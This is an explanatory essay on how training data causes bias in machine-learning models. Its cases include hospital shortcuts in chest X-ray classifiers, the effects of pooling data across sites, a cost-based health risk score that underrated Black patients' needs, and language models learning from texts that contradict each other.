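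The hospital can also predict the label because the collections were labelled in different ways. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports, and different collections used different programs. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC report that the software labelled as pneumonia, although the radiologist had explicitly found nothing to suggest it. If two programs would label the same X-ray differently, a network can match both only by identifying which hospital the image came from.

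### Recognising a hospital from 64 pixels

Networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues trained one to do this from a small square cut out of the middle of each image. With a square of 128 by 128 pixels, it was right 99.4% of the time. With 8 by 8 pixels, it still identified the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time, and it could tell MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy.

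File format alone does not seem to explain that last result. NIH and PadChest store their images as PNG files, so Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted these to JPG with the same compression as the other two collections. They also resized every image and, in one test, blanked out everything except the heart, the lungs and nearby tissue. A network still identified the collection with an F1 score of 99%. Given only the outlines of the organs, it scored 89%, while guessing would give about 25%.

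A network can learn to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from without being trained to do so. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal representations of their disease models. It identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from the disease model's training data. The same kind of classifier scored only 70% to 80% when identifying the disease.

### Who gained and who lost

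A model could carry this information without using it. To check, the researchers divided patients into two groups:

- The shortcut group contains the patients for whom the hospital alone would give the right answer. In the edema example, these are sick CheXpert patients and healthy NIH patients.
- The leftover group contains everyone else, here healthy CheXpert patients and sick NIH patients.

Relying on the hospital should make the model more accurate for the shortcut group and less accurate for the leftover group, while better use of medical evidence shouldn't reduce accuracy for either. Accuracy rose for the shortcut group and fell for the leftover group in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell. In 44 of the 47, the patients for whom the model was least accurate belonged to the leftover group.

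Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. Adding NIH images to CheXpert lowers the share of images showing edema from 26% to 17%, and a network trained on a smaller share of positive cases tends to predict edema less often in images from either hospital. That alone would reduce accuracy for sick patients, who are probably the group with the lowest accuracy in most of these tests. The comparisons don't separate this effect from the shortcut, although the lower share of edema alone wouldn't explain why the shortcut group so often gained.

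*SpurBreast* (2025) demonstrates an extreme version of the shortcut with breast MRI scans. In one of its training sets, the strength of the scanner's magnet predicted whether there was a tumour. Models trained on it were almost perfect in validation, but their accuracy dropped to around 50% on test scans because they labelled every scan from the weaker magnet as showing a tumour and every scan from the stronger one as healthy.

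### Easy and hard diseases

Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and often hurt with pneumonia, although the rates of both diseases differ several-fold between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that the results differed because cardiomegaly is easier to detect. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia.

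The odds from the edema example show why this might matter. If the haze were a thousand times as common with edema as without it, the probability of edema would be 99.7% for the CheXpert patient and 96% for the NIH patient, so the answer would be edema at either hospital. The hospital changes the answer only when the X-ray is ambiguous, as most X-rays are for a disease that is hard to detect.

Another hospital can also supply cases that are rare at the original one. Only 0.31% of PadChest images, or about 310, show a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), while MIMIC has about 10,000. A model can gain more from these extra examples of the disease than it loses by learning the shortcut.

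For most diseases, adding data from another hospital did more harm the lower the disease's rate was there compared with the original hospital. The researchers fitted a line to this relationship for each disease, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. That is a fairly loose fit, given that every disease had its own line, so a developer can compare disease rates in advance to spot a risk of harm, but not to predict its size reliably.

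### Balancing the disease rates

Compton and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. The table shows how often models trained on a pair of hospitals did worse than models trained on the original hospital alone, out of 27 comparisons for each added hospital.

| Hospital added | Worse, all images | Worse, balanced |
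|---|---|---|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |

Balancing was a clear improvement overall. It raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm. However, only 33 of those 45 balanced pairs beat the single hospital, so in the other 12 a developer would still have done better to leave the second hospital out. Where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of 61 cases.

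The loss of data is probably the reason. To bring the NIH images up to CheXpert's rate of edema, a developer would keep all 2,400 with edema and about 6,800 of the 110,600 without it, discarding 92% of the collection. When the researchers held the size of the training set constant, balancing reduced worst-group accuracy in 16% of tasks, down from 27%. They balanced the data only by removing images. Giving some images more weight might work better, though earlier research suggests the results would be similar.

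Balancing can also fail when there is plenty of data. It makes disease and hospital independent across the whole dataset, but Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Puli and colleagues (2022) showing that the two can still be linked among images that look alike, if the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. In a constructed example, the disease adds one point of whiteness to an X-ray, and so does hospital B's scanner. Each hospital has 100 patients, 25 of them sick.

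| Whiteness | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 healthy | none |
| 1 | 25 sick | 75 healthy |
| 2 | none | 25 sick |

Although the disease rates are perfectly balanced, the most accurate answer at a whiteness of 1 is "healthy", which misses every sick patient at hospital A. As with the single cut-off for two groups, more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. A mark that identified the scanner would help here, even though the same mark acts as a shortcut in unbalanced data.

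Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), which fits this account because the models trained on that label carried the least information about the hospital. A classifier could identify the hospital from their representations 93% of the time, compared with 99% for other models.

### The Data Addition Dilemma

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe the problem more generally. A hospital that already uses all its own records can grow its dataset only by adding records from elsewhere, which differ from its own in many ways besides disease rates. More examples reduce error, but a shift in the data's distribution can increase it.

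They begin with a simple model of the shift. Let δ₁ be the distance between the hospital's existing data and its future patients, δ₂ the distance between the new source and those patients, n₁ the number of existing records and n the total after the addition. If distances combined in proportion, the distance for the pooled data would be

(n₁/n) × δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × δ₂.

This average is an upper limit for the family of distances they consider. They also prove that the distance increases as the dataset grows if the new source is far enough from the patients the hospital wants to serve.

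Suppose that the sampling error from training on n records is 1/√n, and that training only on another hospital's records adds 2 percentage points of error, or a proportional share of that when the data is mixed. A small hospital with 400 records has a sampling error of 5 points. Adding 1,200 outside records cuts this to 2.5 points, but three-quarters of the data now comes from the other hospital, which adds 1.5 points. The total error falls from 5 points to 4. A large hospital with 10,000 records starts with an error of 1 point. Adding the same 1,200 records cuts its sampling error to 0.94 points but adds 0.21, so its total error rises to 1.16 points.

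For their main experiments, Shen and colleagues took the 12 largest hospitals in eICU, a US database of intensive-care records, and trained models to predict which patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 records for training and 400 for testing. Adding one hospital's data to another's raised AUC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another. Sometimes outside data worked better than a hospital's own. One hospital's AUC rose by 0.06 when the researchers replaced its records with another hospital's. Only 1.9% of its patients had died, which would be about 28 of the 1,500, so its own data may have had too few deaths to learn from.

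Predicting income in South Dakota from US census records gave a clearer example of harm. Adding 12,000 records from California to 4,000 local ones made four of the five models 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate for South Dakotans, and accuracy also fell for the racial group with the worst results. The larger dataset did improve accuracy on a test set drawn from both states.

### Choosing which hospital to add

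Testing every combination of hospitals takes a lot of resources, and a hospital may have to sign an agreement before it can get the full data. Shen and colleagues propose a less demanding test that needs only a sample of records.

1. Train a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from the home hospital's.
2. Apply it to the candidate's records and average the probabilities it gives that they came from the candidate.
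3. Prefer candidates with a low average. A score of about 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the hospitals apart, and a score near 1 means that they are very different.

Scores based on 100 records were almost the same as scores based on 2,000 (a correlation of 0.97). The scores only weakly predicted how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another (a correlation of −0.30). Differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates were not significant predictors, even though the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%. Choosing a partner hospital by its demographics would not have been reliable here.

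In one case study, a model trained on a hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three hospitals with the lowest test scores raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding data from the three with the highest scores lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals left the AUC at 0.842. The test also worked for a second hospital, but it selected the same three partners. Those three may just have had good data, which would make the results weaker evidence that the test can match hospitals to each other.

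It would probably be of little use for chest X-rays. Networks can recognise all four X-ray collections almost perfectly, so every candidate would score close to 1.

Choosing partners to improve results for patients as a whole did not reliably help the worst-served racial group. At one of the two hospitals, adding the three recommended partners raised that group's accuracy from 58% to 83% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 33 points to 5. At the other, the group's accuracy fell from 75% to 50% and the gap grew from 20 points to 45, although overall AUC improved. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely cause. With 400 test patients, some racial groups must have been very small, so neither result is strong evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

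In a follow-up, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan and Shen (2026) similarly report that adding data in eICU and a second intensive-care database could either help or harm subgroup fairness, and that many intuitive ways of selecting data were unreliable. The best approach combined added data with calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies.

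### Pooling in newer medical models

Recent work mostly supports the idea that outside data helps hospitals more when they have little of their own. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems. Average AUC rose only from 0.810 with local training to 0.816. A model trained at the other two sites was useful to a hospital with few records, but local models generally caught up after about 3,000 examples. The researchers had converted all the records to a common format, so incompatible codes don't explain the small gain. They suggest that some outside records may be redundant or "even conflicting" for a particular hospital.

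Small hospitals may have no good alternative to pooling. *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning* (2026) examines suicide risk at 27 Connecticut hospitals, where models trained only on the smallest hospitals' own data performed close to chance. Its method also uses data from hospitals with similar patterns of risk. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) presents a method for predicting dementia that matched or beat a standard alternative at 9 of 10 sites. The method worked best when the training data included a similar site, but it had no advantage without some data from the target site.

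The same dilemma appears in models that outline tumours or cells in medical images. Roy, Enam and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D. to handle Data Distribution Shifts* that adding a similar dataset improved the outlines, while adding a dissimilar one made them worse. They reduced the damage by changing the loss function so that the network separates the object from its background more sharply.

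Very large collections help, but they haven't removed the hospital signal. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models trained on microscope images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and when they confused one type of cancer with another, images from the same centre were the cause. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later analysis of 20 such models. Those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust.

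Pooling seems to have worked without special precautions in at least one large project. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) combined 7.5 million test results from four US medical centres to predict which antibiotics would work against a patient's infection. Adding each patient's hospital as an input changed the median AUC by less than 0.001. A training method designed to protect the worst-served hospital did slightly worse than plain pooling at the one hospital where they report the comparison (0.711 against 0.720).

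One possible reason is that resistance rates were similar across hospitals. When the researchers left out each hospital in turn, its rate was within three percentage points of the training data's rate in 15 of 20 cases, so the hospital was a poor predictor of resistance. The model may also have already been able to infer the hospital from other features.

For hospitals with different rates, they offer an explicit correction:

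logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local).

Here p_model is the model's predicted probability of resistance, π_train is the resistance rate in the training data, π_local is the rate at the new hospital, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The arithmetic is the same as in the edema example, except that the user enters the local rate instead of the network inferring it from the hospital. The correction made the probabilities more accurate in 15 of the 20 cases. The correction can't help a model tell sick patients from healthy ones, because it shifts everyone at a hospital in the same direction and leaves their ranking unchanged.

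## Health risk scores trained on the wrong target

The labels in the chest X-ray collections at least named the disease the model was meant to find. Other systems learn from a proxy for what they are meant to predict, and when that proxy is wrong by different amounts for different groups, the result is label bias. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that it underrated the needs of Black patients because it predicted medical costs instead of illness. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

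### Equal costs and unequal illness

The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total costs in the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

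The algorithm's cost predictions were roughly accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

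Health systems spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same cost.

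### More records of the wrong quantity

A hypothetical example shows the effect of adding more data. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year on a white patient and $1,500 on a Black patient. The program has one place left and two candidates, a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. Their expected costs are $8,000 and $7,500, and both can be estimated from information in the claims, such as last year's spending.

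The model's estimate for each candidate has a random error that shrinks as the training data grows. Suppose the error's standard deviation is $20,000/√n after training on n records from each group, or 10/√n illnesses if the same records were labeled with the number of illnesses instead.

| Records from each group | Typical error in predicted cost | Chance that the sicker patient is chosen, predicting cost | Same chance, predicting illness |
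|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | 43% | 76% |
| 1,600 | $500 | 24% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | $200 | 4% | almost 100% |

With 100 records, the cost model is so imprecise that the sicker patient has a nearly even chance of being chosen. As more records make the model more precise, that chance almost disappears. Adding records only from Black patients would have the same effect, because it would make the estimate of $7,500 more precise. In the three-part split of error, more records reduce the variance, but the model still predicts the wrong quantity.

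### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues' best-known figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, data that would not be available when a model made its prediction.

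They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, without race as an input. The models differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
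| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. The lower share of spending might matter to an insurer that mainly wants to save money. However, Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programs don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing health crises.

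The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random. Enrolling those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

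The new target probably has a milder form of the same fault. A chronic condition counts only if someone has diagnosed it, and people who get less care are likely to have more undiagnosed illness. The 84% reduction is therefore in the recorded gap, and the real gap may have shrunk by less.

A developer may be able to compare targets before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure of how differently two groups' data behave when used to train a model. By this measure, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47 among those with the highest predicted costs, but indistinguishable from zero among those with the most predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained whichever target the researchers used.

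### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared label bias directly with a shortage of data. They altered the training data from seven datasets in two ways and left the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative.

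The table gives four of their eight comparisons. Each gap is the difference in true-positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. The last column shows how well a classifier could identify the group from the other inputs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Gap, original data | Gap, group removed | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped | AUC for identifying the group |
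|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Employment records, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

On the chest X-rays, mislabelling a fifth of the women with a disease did slightly more damage than removing every woman from the training data. Wrong labels also tended to do more damage when the inputs revealed a person's group, because a model that can recognise women can learn to give them fewer positive predictions. In the employment records, where the inputs revealed little about race, the true-positive rate fell for white people too.

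Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that when a fifth of the positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. I don't think their results strongly support this. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

Balancing the groups doesn't protect against bad labels either. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) describes a model that outlines structures in medical images. Training it on an age-balanced dataset with systematically biased outlines increased the disparity between age groups.

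### When an extra input makes decisions worse

In the example of the last place in the program, the cost model could rank the two patients wrongly only because its inputs included more than their illnesses. If it had only their illnesses, it would have to use one average price per illness, say $1,750, and would predict costs of $8,750 for the Black patient and $7,000 for the white patient. These predictions would be less accurate, but they would put the sicker patient first.

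Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. The "kitchen sink" approach gives a model every available input and uses training to determine which are useful. In an interview with Stanford HAI, *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), Nyarko summarizes the usual reasoning for this as "It can't hurt, right?"

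Compare a simple model with a fuller one that has an extra input, both trained to make the best possible predictions of a stand-in label. Their theorem says that adding the input changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

G − 2C.

G is the drop in squared error on the stand-in label from adding an input to the model. C is the average covariance between the prediction made with the extra input and the true outcome, among people with the same values for the other inputs. If the label is the true outcome, C equals G, and the error falls by G. If the label is biased, the extra input increases the error in predicting the true outcome whenever C is less than half of G.

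Suppose the input improves the measured fit by 4 units. The true error falls by 2 if C is 3 and rises by 2 if C is 1, but the developer sees the same improvement in both cases.

The developer should leave out a single extra input with a linear effect if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is uncorrelated with the true outcome or is correlated with the true outcome in one direction and the stand-in label in the other. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more inputs generally still help.

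Policing can make the same feature correlate with arrests and offences in opposite directions. Judges use risk scores trained on arrests to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. In a hypothetical case, police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a tenth in another. One person from each neighbourhood has two arrests, so the first has probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. If each person's number of offences moves halfway towards an average of 10 the following year, the first commits 7 and the second 15, which lead to 3.5 and 1.5 arrests. For people with the same number of past arrests, living in the heavily policed neighbourhood then predicts more arrests but fewer offences.

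Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model used age and past arrests to predict new arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who committed further offences, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted offending better if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, while the fuller model did better if they offended sufficiently more. Which model is better therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

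The health case is stronger because it has a measure of the true outcome. Researchers trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, all about current health, with past costs and demographics left out. Although both models still predicted cost, at every program size the smaller one found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

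In the earlier example of two groups that needed different cut-offs, telling the model which group each case belonged to removed every error because the labels were correct. When labels are biased, the same information can help a model reproduce the bias.

However, leaving out race isn't always safer. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that uses family history, which is underreported to different degrees across racial groups. Without race as an input, the score underestimated risk for Black participants. Adding race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The faulty data here was an input, and including race helped the model correct for it.

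### Brain scans from Black Americans only

Researchers can't always trace a gap to one faulty column. In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) used brain scans to predict 36 test scores and questionnaire results for US children aged 9 to 11. Their models based these predictions on how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together while the children were at rest.

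They then trained three models, each on the same number of children but with a different racial mix, and tested them on Black and white children matched on behaviour, age, head movement and other variables. The table counts the measures on which each model had a clearly lower prediction error for one group.

| Children in the training data | Better for white children | Better for Black children | No clear difference |
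|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Half Black, half white | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| Black only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Training only on Black children improved predictions for them, but the model still did better for white children on half the measures. That is good evidence that the racial mix was only part of the problem. The size of the remaining gap is harder to interpret, because the scans were poor predictors of most measures. Even with the full dataset, only 10 of the 36 measures passed the study's test of predictability, which required, among other things, a correlation above 0.15 between predicted and actual scores.

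The researchers suggest several causes in how the data was measured and processed, but they didn't test them:

- Software aligns each scan to a standard brain template, and the common templates come mostly from people of European descent. Studies of Chinese participants found that a Chinese template distorted their scans less, which makes this plausible. The researchers knew of no equivalent test with an African template.
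- The map that divided the brain into regions also came from a mostly white sample. A later study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, drew a separate map for each person and still found connection patterns that predicted race or ethnicity, with education and substance use accounting for a substantial part of the link. Individual maps evidently don't remove all group differences, but the result doesn't establish whether they would narrow the gap in predicting behaviour.
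- The psychological tests may not measure the same thing equally well in every group. This would be label bias, and there is a long record of concern about it, but no direct evidence that it caused this gap.

*Why eliminating A.I. bias is harder than it seems* (Kahn, 2022) adds a suspicion that scanners are calibrated on white patients. This has the weakest support because the paper's own discussion of causes doesn't mention it.

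Another explanation, with more direct evidence, is that a model can make larger errors for a group because that group's scores vary more. In *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) found that, in the same cohort, 27 of the 36 behavioural measures varied more among Black children and three varied more among white children. They attribute this to unequal social conditions. In their simulations, the group whose scores varied more had larger prediction errors even though the relationship between inputs and scores was the same in both groups.

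This probably explains only part of the earlier result. Li and colleagues had matched the children on their scores, and the remaining differences in spread weren't statistically significant. Fields and colleagues also show that the result depends on how accuracy is measured. Squared error was higher for Black children on 18 of the 20 scores that their models could predict, but predicted and actual scores were more closely correlated for Black children on 15.

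### Relabelling as a change to the data

Someone who thinks bias is mainly a data problem can reply that relabelling is itself a change to the data. Obermeyer and colleagues agree, writing that no new fitting procedure is necessary and that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", specifically the labels. The health score is therefore a poor example of bias caused by the learning procedure. It also gives little support for collecting more diverse records, because the successful correction used the same patients and inputs.

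A developer needs access to more claims to collect more of the same data. Relabelling also requires someone to decide what the program is for, since "health" could mean avoidable hospital stays, the number of chronic conditions or something else. The developer needs a way to measure that outcome and enough medical knowledge to notice if the new measure has the same fault as the old one. In this case the researchers had health records linked to the claims and scores, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial algorithm.

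Good documentation would make the problem easier to spot. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a dataset's creators explain who chose its labels and how the labels were produced, and that they flag risky proxies, such as the cost of care used as a measure of need.

A developer who can't relabel all the training data may be able to measure the true outcome for a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using such a sample to test which inputs help, even if it is too small to train a model. Even a small sample may be impossible to get for crime, because many offences never reach the police. More arrest records wouldn't include those offences, so the developer would have to rely on assumptions about how arrests relate to offending.

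## Language models trained on texts that contradict each other

A developer who finds that a training label is wrong can sometimes replace it, as researchers did when they used chronic conditions instead of medical costs. Making such corrections throughout a language model's training data is impractical because there is more text than anyone could check. Developers usually add texts that contradict the unwanted pattern, but the old texts remain in the training data.

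A more diverse training collection contains texts that contradict each other, as web text already does. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up conflicting evidence.

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. (Strictly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one.) Its loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that a share a of the texts continue a certain sentence with "she" and the rest continue it with "he". If p is the probability that the model gives to "she", the average loss is

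−a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = a. A model that can't tell the texts apart therefore learns the proportion.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 texts about nurses, 80 with "she" and 20 with "he", and gives "she" a probability of 80%. A developer adds 60 texts about male nurses to lower that probability to 50%, but the new texts are all formal articles and the original 100 are casual posts. If the model predicts 50% regardless of style, its average loss is 0.69. If it always predicts "he" in the articles and keeps its old 80% for "she" in the posts, the loss is only 0.31. Training therefore favours the second option, and a user who writes casually gets the same association as before.

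### Mathematics problems with two answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what small language models learn when their training texts contradict each other. The main collection has 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice with its working written out in English, once correctly and once with an error. The errors are random in one version of the collection, while in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule.

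The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one, but this is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half the solutions are correct, and there are ten possible errors that it can't choose between. It gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has no overall preference for it. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors that could have appeared:

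share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …].

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Share of the correct solution, random errors | Share of the correct solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
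| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, a modest preference. The same model scored 87.4% on the pairwise test, which exaggerates its lead over chance about fourfold. The result on a second collection of problems was 59.4%.

The low figures for the smaller models don't mean that they favoured errors, because small models put some probability on solutions that never appeared in training. Even with no false rule in its data, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% to the correct answer on a similar measure, while one with 86 million assigned it 99.7%.

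No model preferred the correct solution over one that followed a consistent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter texts higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. Half the paragraphs had consistent replacements, such as "Japan" for every "France", and the models preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs.

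Frequency mattered much more than correctness here. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is sound for these problems because each has only one possible error. Adding correct examples to such a collection would help only by making the correct rule more frequent.

### When a cue selects the error

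Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on texts in which a cue determined which error appeared. The false answer was the true product plus an offset from a table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. For example, if the digit 3 stood for an offset of 7, the false answer to 13 × 4 would be 59 instead of 52.

| How the texts selected the false answer | Share of the correct answer |
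|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By one rule for all problems | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| By a formula that the models failed to learn | 53.2% to 56.1% |

The models favored the correct answer least when they could easily learn the cue. They favored it about as much when the errors followed a formula they couldn't learn as when the errors were random.

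In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the cue selected. Its overall share was 43%, which implies that the selected error had roughly 23% and other errors had the remaining 33%. These results may reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic rather than a real shift towards the false rule, and Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell which. The texts with random errors and those with the easy cue also contained different problems, so the two sets of models may not have been equally good at arithmetic.

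### Two failed explanations and an exception

The paper started from the idea that models tend to learn whichever set of answers has the shorter description, and so learn true answers because these are easier to compress. Krestnikov ran two experiments to test this, and neither supported it.

In the first, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise test score from 47% to 79%, which an earlier version of the paper used as its main evidence. But the correct solution's share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the models had divided the same probability among more errors.

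In the second experiment, the false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers, and a larger table made the rule's description longer. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared only with the error in the training data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with every error the rule could have produced. Krestnikov now treats both experiments as negative controls, which show how large an effect the wrong measure can produce by itself.

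The 55.6% figure is an exception to the main result. A table with one number is a single consistent rule, yet models of every size favored the correct answer, so consistency alone evidently doesn't determine whether models favor a false rule. This rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct, which may have contributed to the result, but the paper offers no tested explanation.

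These experiments tested mathematics and, in one case, Wikipedia text, but not stereotypes. A multiplication problem has one correct answer, whereas a text about a female nurse and a text about a male nurse can both be true. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. The comparison is still useful because many texts repeat a stereotype in the same direction, which makes it more like a consistent rule than a set of random errors. Adding better examples to the training data probably won't be enough to make a model discard it.

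### Contradictions in fine-tuning data

Developers pretrain most language models on a very large general collection of text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of example answers. They might hope that fine-tuning resolves any contradictions left by pretraining.

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on the examples used to train them. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, asked it repeatedly and counted the example as unlearned if the model was right less than 20% of the time. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned. That figure combines five causes, including missing background knowledge and too little training. Two of the five are contradictions within the fine-tuning data and contradictions between that data and what the model learned in pretraining.

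To handle contradictions in the data, the researchers looked for pairs of similar examples and had other language models judge the answers. They deleted examples with wrong answers. If both answers in a pair were right, they kept both but put them in separate batches, the small groups of examples that a model processes between updates to its parameters. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points in the four models they tested, for instance from 82.3% to 85.1% in Qwen-7B. Deleting every example that seemed to conflict worked less well.

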